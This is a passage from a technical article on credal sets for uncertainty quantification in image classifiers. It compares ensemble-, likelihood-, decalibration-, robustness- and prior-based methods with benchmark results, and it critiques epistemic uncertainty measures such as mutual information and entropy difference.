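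A credal set also differs from a set of labels. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to choose a probability threshold and returns every label whose predicted probability exceeds it, so that the returned labels include the correct one in, say, 90% of cases on similar data. A set containing both "vase" and "faces" may come from a network that recognizes the image as a Rubin figure or from one that has learned nothing about vases. A credal set distinguishes these two situations. Caprio and colleagues compute both kinds of set for each input, using the credal set to measure uncertainty and returning a set of labels if the uncertainty is low enough.

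A class's interval is the range of a few networks' outputs, not a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The range of outputs has no such rate, and adding networks can only widen it. Even if the true probability behaved like one more random draw from the same source as five networks' outputs, it would be the largest or smallest of the six values, and so outside the range, a third of the time.

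### The argument for sets

Defenders of credal sets argue as follows:

1. Ignorance about outcomes differs from knowledge that they are equally likely, and a record of uncertainty should preserve the difference.
2. A single distribution is the same in both cases.
3. A second-order distribution can preserve the difference, but it must give weights to the candidate distributions, even where the evidence supports no particular weights.
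4. A credal set preserves the difference and requires only a division of the candidates into plausible and implausible.

Proponents of credal sets conclude that a set represents uncertainty about the model more faithfully than a distribution over candidate models does. Löhr and colleagues argue that this is because distributions always involve assumptions beyond the division of candidates into plausible and implausible.

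Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), suggests that the difference also matters for choice. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. A second-order distribution doesn't help someone who maximises expected winnings, because it averages to a single probability for blue. In the credal set, the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Comparing worst cases gives 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" against 1/3 for "red or yellow", which matches the choices. Critics reply that people may suspect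 a trick from whoever offers the bet, and some experiments find the pattern less often than its fame suggests.

A Bayesian who expresses ignorance with equal weights gets probabilities that depend on how the problem is described. A flat Dirichlet over three classes gives class 1 an average probability of 1/3. If the designer of the data set merges classes 2 and 3, a flat Dirichlet gives class 1 an average probability of 1/2, although nobody has learned anything about class 1. The set of all distributions allows class 1 any probability from 0 to 1 in both cases. Continuous quantities have the same problem. If ice stays in a cloud for between one and two hours, equal weights on all durations give a 50% probability that it stays less than 90 minutes. Equal weights on all fall rates, which are inversely proportional to the duration, give 67%.

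### What Bayesians reply

Bayesians object that a credal set is arbitrary too, because it needs a boundary. The interval set above treats (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) as fully plausible and excludes (0.61, 0.1, 0.29). If a single probability is too exact, the edge of a set seems too exact as well, and the same reasoning would lead to sets of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pragmatic answer that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. A Bayesian can justify stopping at a second-order distribution in the same way. *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) combines precise and imprecise probabilities in one model.

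They also point out that a hierarchical prior, a distribution over the possible chances, already represents doubt. Starting from a flat distribution over a coin's bias, one toss that lands heads raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, one more head raises it only from 1/2 to 0.505. The defenders reply that this describes how beliefs will change but does not justify preferring to bet on the well-tested coin today. The two sides disagree about whether that preference needs a justification.

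A second-order distribution can distinguish some situations that a convex set cannot. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin compared two tennis matches, one where nothing is known about either player and one where one player is known to be far better, but it isn't known which. In both matches, the convex set for a given player's chance of winning runs from about 0 to about 1. A second-order distribution can be spread across that range for the first match and concentrated near its two ends for the second. The width of an interval is therefore an unreliable measure of the amount of evidence, because conflicting evidence can widen it as much as missing evidence can.

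A more serious difficulty is that credal sets can make learning from experience impossible, as *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard, 2013) argues. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and a person's set contains every probability from 0 to 1 that the coin favours heads. Ten heads in a row multiply the odds that it does by 3.5 billion. But a prior of one in a trillion rises only to 0.35%, and the set contains even smaller priors, so the range is still 0 to 1 after any number of heads.

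Walley accepted this as the natural result of starting from complete ignorance and recommended starting with slightly narrower sets. If the starting range is 0.01 to 0.99, three heads raise the lower probability to 0.88. The choice of 0.01 is an assumption, much like a prior. Others would remove any distribution that fits the evidence very badly.

New information can also widen a set. In an example by Roger White, you know nothing about a statement X. He writes whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side of a fair coin, writes the other on the tails side, and hides which side is heads. The coin lands with X facing up. The chance that it landed heads now equals the probability that X is true, so your probability for heads goes from exactly 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1. Seeing not-X would have had the same effect, so you know in advance that looking at the coin will leave you less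 sure, which seems odd. Defenders reply that every distribution in the set updated correctly, and that the two results produce different sets, one linking heads to X and the other linking heads to not-X. The interval for heads does not show that link, just as class intervals do not show the connections between the three networks' probabilities.

The remaining objection to credal sets concerns scoring. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score for imprecise probabilities is strictly proper. Under squared error, a forecast of 0.5 for heads gets a penalty of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. If a forecast of "0.3 to 0.7" gets a penalty of 0.3 either way, it always does worse than 0.5, so nobody has a reason to report it. If its penalty is 0.2, someone who is certain that the coin is fair does better by reporting the interval. Defenders of credal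 sets have proposed weaker conditions that scores for sets can meet.

Instead of a single score, Löhr and colleagues report coverage and efficiency, which is 1 minus the average length of the class intervals. A large set can easily cover everything, so they treat one method as better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. But efficiency depends only on the intervals, so the hull and the interval set above both score 0.5, although the interval set has nearly twice the area. The interval set's coverage can't be lower than the hull's, so the hull can never rank higher on these two measures. Second-order distributions also have a scoring problem, the one Bengs and colleagues identified in networks that output a Dirichlet.

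For neural networks, the two representations differ less than they do in the philosophical argument. Wang and colleagues build both from the same members, using equal weights on the members' predictions for the second-order distribution and the interval limits for the credal set. This credal set does not start from total ignorance, so it avoids the learning problem, but it also omits whatever the training procedure left out. If five networks all give an unfamiliar image the same prediction, their credal set is a single point, and each class's lower and upper probabilities are equal.

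## How networks are made to predict credal sets

A designer building a credal set needs a rule for which distributions count as plausible. Some methods accept whatever the members of an ensemble predict. Others accept the predictions of models that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one, models trained to withstand an assumed shift in the data, or models that start from different priors. The rule determines what makes a set wide, and so what a user can conclude from a wide set.

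Most of the experiments below train ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs and then check whether pictures from other datasets get wider credal sets. The score for a picture is the highest entropy of any distribution in its set minus the lowest, and the AUROC figures are based on this score.

### The spread of the members

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, turn an existing ensemble or Bayesian network into a credal predictor without retraining it. Their credal wrapper has three steps:

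1. Run the input through every member of the ensemble, or through several networks sampled from an approximate posterior.
2. For each class $k$, record the lowest probability $l_k$ and the highest probability $u_k$ that any member gives it.
3. Return the interval set that these limits define.

A user who needs a single prediction can take the intersection probability, which moves every class the same fraction $\beta$ of the way from its lower limit to its upper limit:

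$$p^*_k = l_k + \beta\,(u_k - l_k), \qquad \beta = \frac{1 - \sum_j l_j}{\sum_j (u_j - l_j)}.$$

On input C in the earlier table, four networks gave class 1 a probability of 0.5 and one gave it 0.9. Here $\beta$ is 0.5, so the intersection probability of class 1 is 0.7, compared with an average of 0.58. The one network that differs therefore counts as much as the other four together, which helps if it is the only one that recognises the input and hurts if it is the only one that is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the intersection probability had a lower calibration error than the average on corrupted images.

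The tests used ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks, a deeper relative of ResNet-18. The wrapper and the plain ensemble use the same members, so any difference comes from how each scores their disagreement. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar rose from 0.896 with mutual information to 0.938 with the credal score. With CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.738 to 0.802. On ImageNet, where the unfamiliar pictures were ones that classifiers tend to mistake for known objects, it rose only from 0.657 to 0.662. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the entropy of the averaged prediction did better than either score, reaching 0.948.

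Because a single member can set a limit, one badly trained network can make every set too wide. Credal ensembling, which Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke published in 2025, removes such outliers. Löhr and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Average the members' predictions for the input.
2. Measure the distance of each prediction from the average.
3. Discard a chosen share of the predictions, starting with the furthest.
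4. Return the convex hull of the rest.

Discarding one prediction in five on input C removes the 0.9 and shrinks the set to the single point 0.5. Löhr and colleagues tried this on ensembles of 20 networks, and it did not improve the detection of unfamiliar pictures. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.955 with all 20 predictions, 0.944 with the closest eight and 0.921 with the closest two. It fell in the same way for four other collections.

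In both methods, the width of the set depends on how much the random start and data order change a network's prediction and how many networks the designer trains. Neither method tests whether models that the training runs never reached would fit the data equally well.

### Fit to the training data

Löhr and colleagues define plausibility by fit. If $L(h)$ is the probability that model $h$ gives to all the training labels together, its relative likelihood is

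$$\gamma(h) = \frac{L(h)}{L(h_{\text{best}})},$$

where $h_{\text{best}}$ is the best-fitting model in the class. The designer chooses a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the credal set for an input contains the predictions of all models with $\gamma(h) \ge \alpha$.

For example, if a coin lands heads six times in ten, the best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6, and a chance of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82. A threshold of 0.8 therefore gives a set from just under 0.5 to 0.70, which includes a fair coin. Raising the threshold to 0.9 narrows the set to between 0.53 and 0.67 and excludes the fair coin.

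*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) notes that $-2\log\gamma(h)$ is the statistic behind classical likelihood-ratio tests and confidence regions. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that, for well-behaved models and large samples, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution when $h$ is the true model, with one degree of freedom for each free parameter. His theorem converts a threshold $\alpha$ into a confidence level. With one parameter, $\alpha = 0.15$ gives roughly a 95% confidence region, which for the coin runs from 0.30 to 0.85, while $\alpha = 0.8$ gives about 50%. A 95% region needs a threshold of about 0.0001 with ten parameters and would need roughly $e^{-5{,}000{,}000}$ with ten million. The theorem also assumes a unique best setting of the parameters and far more data than parameters. Large networks meet neither condition, so for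 them $\alpha$ is a hyperparameter to tune, with no known confidence level.

The definition itself correctly handles Young's hidden bit, the case of the drug tested only in adults. A model in which the drug always works in children fits the adult data as well as one in which it never does, so both have a relative likelihood of 1. The credal set for a child therefore runs from 0 to 1 at every threshold, however many adults the researchers test.

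The difficulty is finding the plausible models, since nobody can search all the weight settings of a network. Löhr and colleagues approximate the set with $M$ networks:

1. Train one network in the usual way and treat it as the best-fitting model.
2. Spread $M - 1$ target values evenly from $\alpha$ upwards. With $M = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the targets are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.
3. Give each remaining network random starting weights, then set the constant term for one class in its last layer to 100. The untrained network is then certain of that class, and different networks start out certain of different classes.
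4. Train each of these networks until its relative likelihood reaches its target, and stop.
5. Record the lowest and highest probability of each class over all $M$ networks, as the credal wrapper does.

With ordinary initialization, the untrained networks all predict nearly equal probabilities for every class, so their credal set begins as a small region at the centre of the simplex. With biased initialization, it begins as the whole simplex and shrinks during training. A network that stops at its target likelihood is only one of many models with that likelihood, and the procedure doesn't search for the one with the most extreme prediction. It could therefore miss one of the two models in the hidden-bit example.

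Löhr and colleagues tested the method with 20 ResNet-18 networks. About 50 people labeled each test image, and the distribution of their labels serves as the true distribution for measuring coverage. Average width is the average length of the class intervals.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha = 1$ | 50% | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.916 |
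| Relative likelihood, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 58% | 0.11 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 68% | 0.18 | 0.739 | 0.796 |
| Relative likelihood, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 75% | 0.23 | 0.582 | 0.700 |
| Credal wrapper | 45% | 0.04 | 0.957 | 0.916 |

Lowering the threshold $\alpha$ makes the sets more likely to contain the human distribution but worse at identifying unfamiliar pictures, because it includes poor networks that disagree about familiar pictures too. No single value of $\alpha$ serves both purposes, so the choice depends on what the sets will be used for.

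The accuracies of the individual networks suggest that the experiments did not apply the threshold to the likelihood of the whole training set. Over 50,000 images, a relative likelihood of 0.8 allows the total log loss to rise by only 0.22 (in natural logarithms). Yet the weakest network classified 86% of test images correctly with $\alpha = 0.8$ and 49% with $\alpha = 0.2$, compared with 94% for the reference network. These figures fit a threshold applied per image. If so, the networks' relative likelihood for the full training set at $\alpha = 0.8$ is closer to $0.8^{50{,}000}$, and the threshold means something very different for a network than for the coin.

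The width of these sets depends on $\alpha$, on the biased starts and on whether training reaches its targets. When Löhr and colleagues raised the constant in step 3 from 100 to 500, some sets became wide even at strict thresholds, probably because some networks never reached their targets. Width that arises this way reflects a failure of the optimiser rather than the evidence in the data.

### Decalibration

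Hofman and colleagues keep the likelihood threshold but need only one trained network. Their method, decalibration, adjusts the network's logits to find how inaccurate its probabilities can become before the likelihood of the training labels falls below the threshold. Temperature scaling also adjusts logits, but to make the probabilities more accurate.

1. Compute the trained network's logits on a labelled data set, normally the training set.
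2. For one class $k$, add the same constant $t$ to that class's logit on every example, and compute how much the log-likelihood of the labels changes.
3. Find the smallest and largest $t$ for which the relative likelihood is still at least $\alpha$. The log-likelihood has a single peak as $t$ varies, so a simple search finds both.
4. Repeat for every class.
5. For a new input, add the smallest constant to class $k$'s logit to get its lower probability, and the largest to get its upper probability.

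Adding $t$ to a logit multiplies the odds of that class, $p_k/(1 - p_k)$, by $e^t$. Suppose a network gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 on each of ten training examples, six of which belong to class 1. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the calculation is the same as for the coin, and $e^t$ can range from 0.65 to 1.55. A new input with a prediction of 0.9 then gets the interval 0.85 to 0.93, and one with a prediction of 0.5 gets 0.39 to 0.61.

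Hofman and colleagues shift the logit of one class at a time. Shifting several at once would reach more distributions and give wider intervals, but they show that only the upper limits would still be easy to compute.

The shifts are the same for every input, so the credal set depends only on the network's predictive distribution. A Rubin figure and an unfamiliar picture that both get a probability of 0.5 therefore get the same set. The set reflects how tightly the labelled data as a whole constrain the network's probabilities.

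The experiments are consistent with this. The AUROC for house numbers was highest at $\alpha = 1$, where it was 0.894, and dropped to 0.744 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and to 0.303, much worse than guessing, at $\alpha = 0.4$. In theory $\alpha = 1$ leaves only a single distribution and no score, so the best result must come from slack in the training or in the numerical search. Another single-network method, deep deterministic uncertainty, measures how common the network's internal features are in the training data. It reached 0.973 with the same trained network, but it did worse than decalibration on pictures of clothing and does not produce a credal set.

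Decalibration did better on coverage, achieving high coverage on CIFAR-10 with narrower sets than the ensemble method based on relative likelihood. It also works on models that users cannot retrain. Hofman and colleagues applied it to CLIP, which classifies pictures by matching them with written descriptions. They had no access to CLIP's training data, so they used the CIFAR-10 training pictures for step 1. When CLIP misclassified a picture of a ship in a dry dock, the intervals were wide for several classes. But BiomedCLIP, a version for medical images, misclassified one melanoma with high confidence and narrow intervals. Probably no likelihood threshold applied to the logits would catch that error, because a confident prediction stays confident under moderate shifts.

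### An assumed shift in the data

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a network for data that differ from its training set. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. The robust version imagines an adversary who reweights the training examples to make the loss as high as possible, within limits. If $\ell_n$ is the loss on example $n$ and no weight may exceed $1/\delta$, the network minimises

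$$\max_{w} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \ell_n, \qquad 0 \le w_n \le \frac{1}{\delta}, \quad \sum_n w_n = N.$$

The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the fraction $\delta$ of examples with the highest losses. For four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 2.0, the ordinary average is 0.75. With $\delta = 0.5$, only the two worst examples count, and the robust loss is 1.35. The designer sets $\delta$ according to how much they expect future data to shift, with smaller values for larger shifts.

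Credal deep ensembles, which Kaizheng Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, use this idea to train a network that outputs its own intervals:

1. Replace the last layer with one that has two outputs for each class, a lower and an upper probability.
2. Train the upper probabilities with the ordinary log loss on the whole batch.
3. Train the lower probabilities only on the fraction $\delta$ of the batch with the highest losses. The recommended value is 0.5.
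4. Repeat from several random starts.

The upper probabilities are an optimistic prediction, and the lower ones are a pessimistic one. When Löhr and colleagues reimplemented the method, the two nearly coincided, with an average interval width of 0.001 on CIFAR-10. The sets contained the distribution of human labels for 9% of images. The researchers attribute the narrow intervals to the loss, which pulls the lower probability towards the upper one as training succeeds. The AUROC for detecting house numbers was still 0.943, because even tiny intervals can rank the pictures well.

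Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that all the members of such an ensemble assume the same shift, so they still differ mainly because of their random starts. Their method, CreDRO, gives each member a different assumption:

1. Choose the largest shift to consider, $\delta_G$, with a default of 0.5.
2. Space the members' values of $\delta$ evenly from $\delta_G$ to 1. Five members get 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1.
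3. For each batch, let each member compute its losses, sort them, and train only on its own fraction $\delta$ of the hardest examples.
4. For a new input, record the lowest and highest probability per class, as in the credal wrapper.

With 20 ResNet-18 networks, CreDRO had an AUROC of 0.974 for house numbers and 0.925 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.957 and 0.916 for the credal wrapper. Its averaged prediction was also more accurate than an ordinary ensemble's on CIFAR-10 (96.4% against 95.7%). In a medical imaging test, networks learned to find tumour tissue in slides from three centres that use the same make of scanner, then classified slides from two centres that use other scanners. As each model abstained on its most uncertain slides, accuracy improved more with CreDRO than with an ordinary ensemble, and it got worse with credal deep ensembles.

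It is less clear that the assumed shift is the reason. Wang and colleagues varied $\delta_G$ from 0.5 to 0.9 in ensembles of five. At 0.5 one member ignores the easier half of every batch, and at 0.9 no member ignores more than a tenth, yet the AUROC for house numbers stayed between 0.958 and 0.966. They attribute this stability to the range of values across members. A simpler explanation also fits. Concentrating on hard examples may improve every member, as the higher accuracy suggests, and the exact size of the shift may matter little.

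Hard examples may also be mislabelled. When Wang and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the training labels, CreDRO still reached 0.889 for house numbers, while no other method exceeded 0.84. But credal deep ensembles did better on pictures of clothing, reaching 0.933 against CreDRO's 0.898.

The width of a CreDRO set depends on how much a prediction changes when training favours hard examples and when the random start changes. Reweighting covers only shifts towards cases already in the training set. If researchers have tested a drug only in adults, no weighting of the adults represents children. CreDRO can prepare a model for a hospital where difficult cases are more common, but nothing in the method specifically widens the set for kinds of input missing from the training data.

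### Sets of priors

Bayesian methods can also produce credal sets, by using several priors instead of one. Suppose a person's prior for a coin counts as two imaginary tosses, and the person allows any split of them between heads and tails. After six heads in ten real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from $6/12 = 0.50$ to $8/12 = 0.67$. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, it ranges from 0.599 to 0.601. The width of the range depends on how much the priors differ and how much data there is.

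Credal Bayesian deep learning, which Michele Caprio and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to networks:

1. Choose several priors over the weights.
2. Find an approximate posterior for each prior with variational inference.
3. Sample networks from each posterior and compute their predictions.
4. Return the convex hull of the predictions.

In principle, giving networks different priors has an advantage over random starts. The corner pixels of handwritten digits are always black, so the weights on them keep their prior distribution. Networks with different priors would therefore keep disagreeing about a digit with bright corners, no matter how many ordinary digits they were trained on.

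The available test, by Löhr and colleagues, is less encouraging. They found no public code, so they reimplemented the method from its description. They used 20 priors, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 0.1 to 2, and drew one network from each posterior. On CIFAR-10, the sets were more than three times as wide as the credal wrapper's but contained the distribution of human labels less often (33% of images against 45%). The individual networks were also less accurate, at 85% to 88% against about 94%.

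This result may be weak evidence about sets of priors. To get the networks to train, Löhr and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.0000001, and the prior affects variational inference only through this penalty. If their log loss is an average over examples, as is usual, Bayes' rule implies a weight of 1/50,000, which is 200 times larger. The priors would then have had little influence on the fitted posteriors, and much of the width probably came from random starts and sampling.

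### Computation and many classes

Nearly all of these methods train many networks. Hofman and colleagues timed them on CIFAR-10, using ten networks for each method except decalibration. In the table, the two likelihood-based methods use $\alpha = 0.95$, and credal ensembling discards no members.

| Method | Training, minutes | Prediction, seconds | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
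| Decalibration | 36 | 1.5 | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| Relative likelihood | 211 | 11.5 | 0.921 | 0.896 |
| Credal wrapper | 356 | 11.4 | 0.953 | 0.912 |
| Credal ensembling | 356 | 11.4 | 0.949 | 0.909 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 417 | 11.4 | 0.944 | 0.908 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 497 | 12.7 | 0.880 | 0.859 |

Early stopping lets the relative-likelihood method train in about 40% less time than the wrapper. Decalibration takes a tenth of the wrapper's training time, because its only substantial computation is training the one network that any user needs anyway.

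The prediction times leave out the entropy calculation, which can take much longer. In the CreDRO experiments, five networks took about two seconds to predict the test images. A general-purpose solver then took about two minutes to find the highest and lowest entropy in each interval set, and five minutes for convex hulls.

The computation takes longer with more classes, so Wang and colleagues included a shortcut in the credal wrapper. It keeps the classes with the highest intersection probabilities and merges the rest into one class with its own probability limits, which leaves a smaller problem to solve. They used 20 classes instead of 100 for CIFAR-100 and 50 instead of 1,000 for ImageNet. Keeping more classes improved the detection of unfamiliar pictures but took longer. Merging also hides any disagreement about which of the unlikely classes is correct.

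Convex hulls also become a problem when there are many classes. The hull of 20 predictions has at most 19 dimensions, while the simplex for 1,000 classes has 999, so a true distribution will almost never lie inside the hull. Even with ten classes, in the tests by Löhr and colleagues, the hull of 20 ordinary networks' predictions contained the human distribution for none of the CIFAR-10 images, although interval sets from the same kind of ensemble contained it for 45%. Their own method has a related limit, since its biased starts cover the whole simplex only if there are at least as many networks as classes.

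Distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of an ensemble, makes prediction faster but still requires training the ensemble first. A 2025 method uses it to produce credal sets from a single network. Other researchers use the labels to judge which distributions are plausible. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) use conformal prediction to build credal sets with a guaranteed coverage rate, but their method requires calibration examples labelled with a distribution over the classes, so Löhr and colleagues left it out of their comparison. A September 2026 method learns credal predictions from imprecise annotations, and an October 2026 method builds the set from nearby training points.

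## Turning a spread of predictions into one number

A system that abstains on its least certain inputs, or sends them to a person, has to rank inputs by uncertainty, so it needs one number for each. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore separate the method that produces a group of predictions from the measure that summarises it. Users can pair any measure that works on samples with any method that produces several predictions. Nearly all the AUROC figures for credal sets in the last section come from one measure, the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Other measures can rank the same inputs differently.

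### Scores for a collection of members

Let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability that member $m$ gives class $k$, and $\bar{p}_k$ the average over the $M$ members. In this notation, the mutual information from the standard decomposition is

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).$$

It estimates how much someone's log loss would fall, on average, if they learned which member was right. Label-wise variance, from *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), does the same for squared error:

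$$\text{LWV} = \sum_k \Big[\bar{p}_k(1-\bar{p}_k) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k}(1-p_{m,k})\Big].$$

The bracket simplifies to the variance of the members' probabilities for class $k$. The total is the disagreement term that Abe and colleagues used to compare ensembles with larger networks.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to move the probability in one until it matches the other. As an epistemic score, it measures how far the members have to move, on average, to reach one common prediction $q$:

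$$\text{WD} = \min_q \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_{m,k} - q_k|.$$

With two classes, the best $q$ is the median of the members' predictions. (Some versions add up the distances without dividing by $M$, which does not affect the ranking of inputs if the number of members is fixed.)

### Scores for a credal set

The entropy difference of a credal set $\mathcal{K}$ is the gap between its most and least uncertain distributions:

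$$H_{\text{diff}} = \max_{p \in \mathcal{K}} H(p) - \min_{p \in \mathcal{K}} H(p).$$

The generalised Hartley measure extends a 1928 idea of Ralph Hartley, who measured the uncertainty of a list of possible answers by the logarithm of its length. It spreads one unit of belief over all the subsets $A$ of the classes and averages the logarithm of their sizes:

$$\text{GH} = \sum_{A} m(A) \log_2 |A|, \qquad m(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A \setminus B|}\, \underline{P}(B).$$

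Here $m(A)$ is the belief that supports $A$ as a whole but not any smaller part of it. The three networks in the earlier credal example gave each class a lower probability of 0.1 and each pair of classes 0.4. Each class therefore gets a belief of 0.1, each pair gets $0.4 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.2$, and the remaining 0.1 goes to all three classes together. Single classes contribute nothing, because $\log_2 1 = 0$, so the score is $3 \times 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1.58 = 0.76$.

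Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event:

$$\text{MMI} = \max_A \big[\overline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(A)\big].$$

In the same example it is 0.5. With two classes, it equals the generalised Hartley measure, and both equal the width of the interval for class 1.

### Four inputs under six scores

In the table, A, B and C are the inputs from the earlier table of five networks. On a new input, D, the networks give class 1 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The credal scores use the interval set.

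| Score | A (all 0.5) | B (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) | C (four 0.5, one 0.9) | D (0.3 to 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Label-wise variance | 0 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Entropy difference | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

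All six measures are zero on A, where the networks agree, and none ranks any input above B. They rank C and D differently. Mutual information and label-wise variance are higher on C because they give extra weight to large deviations, and C has one. The Wasserstein distance is higher on D, where four networks deviate a little. The generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision rank C and D equally because their interval widths are equal.

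Unlike the other measures, entropy difference gives B and C the same value, although the interval for B runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and the interval for C only from 0.5 to 0.9. Entropy is highest at one half and falls equally on both sides, so extending the interval from 0.5 down to 0.1 doesn't change the difference between its highest and lowest entropy. An interval from 0.5 to 1 means that class 1 is at least as likely as class 2, yet its entropy difference is a full bit, the same as for the interval from 0 to 1, which represents complete ignorance.

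The score also depends heavily on where an interval lies. An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 has an entropy difference of 0.03 bits, while an equally wide interval from 0.1 to 0.3 has a difference of 0.41 bits.

### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that an epistemic score should have and argue that mutual information lacks several of them. One is that the score should be highest under complete ignorance. Yet mutual information is only 0.28 bits when every possible bias of a coin is considered equally likely. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when someone is sure that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and considers the two equally likely. That person knows something about the coin, so Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between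 the candidates better than it measures ignorance.

Whether this is a defect depends on how the score is used. Young's hidden bit, the drug that either always or never works in children, is a case of two extreme candidates. A single label settles it, so 1 bit is the right value for someone deciding whether to collect that label. A label for the coin with a flat prior gives much less information. Mutual information suits decisions about which labels to collect, but it is a poor measure of how little the model has learned. Interval width is 1 for both coins, because the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 in each case.

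Another property is that moving a distribution without changing its shape should leave its epistemic score unchanged. Mutual information lacks this property. It is 0.039 bits for a belief spread evenly over biases from 0.3 to 0.7, 0.043 bits for 0.45 to 0.85, and 0.068 bits for 0.6 to 1. (Wimmer and colleagues print 0.08 for the second case, but the formula gives 0.043.) Defenders of the score can reply that equal gaps in probability don't always matter equally. If two ensemble members put the chance of a fatal error at 0.001 and 0.01, their estimates differ by a factor of ten, and log loss reflects this.

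Spreading the candidate predictions further around the same mean always raises mutual information, because entropy is strictly concave and their average entropy therefore falls. A third complaint, Wimmer and colleagues' claim that mutual information can fail to rise in this case, is therefore wrong. Their example changes the mean as well as the spread.

Wimmer and colleagues' most far-reaching objection is to adding the two kinds of uncertainty together. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale and total uncertainty is the sum of the two kinds, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, whatever the coin's bias. The entropy-based measures avoid this result only because mutual information, their epistemic term, is not at its maximum at that point. The aleatoric uncertainty for a coin nobody has tossed comes out as 0.72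 bits, although all anyone can infer is that the true value lies between 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that with an ideal epistemic score, total minus epistemic uncertainty would be at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

They tested this on image classifiers, using ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations with ten samples. As the training set grew from 1% to 100% of MNIST or CIFAR-10, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell in three of four cases, although the noise in the pictures had not changed. In another test, networks trained to tell wide rectangles from tall ones were shown random polygons. Both methods reported more uncertainty, but the Laplace approximation attributed almost all of the increase to epistemic uncertainty, while the ensemble split it between epistemic and aleatoric. The Laplace total was also about five times as high.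 Both methods used the same formula, so the difference comes from the members, and a better formula would not necessarily remove it.

Wimmer and colleagues suggest either looking for scores with better properties for second-order distributions or replacing the distributions with, for example, credal sets. They warn that the second option does not necessarily make uncertainty easier to measure.

### What to measure in a credal set

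*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, 2022) criticises the existing uncertainty scores for credal sets, including entropy difference, which is the maximum entropy minus the minimum. Maximum entropy is a reasonable measure of total uncertainty and minimum entropy of aleatoric uncertainty, but their difference has no clear meaning of its own.

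Hüllermeier and colleagues proposed an alternative, limited to two classes, based on two ways an interval can become more uncertain, which they call widening and shifting. Widening makes the interval longer, and shifting moves it closer to one half. Their epistemic score depends only on the interval's width, so C and D get the same score and B gets twice as much. The epistemic and aleatoric parts still add up to the total, but only because they use different scales. Wimmer and colleagues note that epistemic uncertainty can reach values twice as high as aleatoric uncertainty can.

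*Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure* (Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier, 2023) shows that volume works as a measure of model uncertainty with two classes, where it is the length of the interval, but fails with three or more. If two networks predict (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), their convex hull is a line segment with no area, so the score is zero even though the networks strongly favour different classes. This often happens with ensembles, because the hull of a few predictions usually has fewer dimensions than the simplex.

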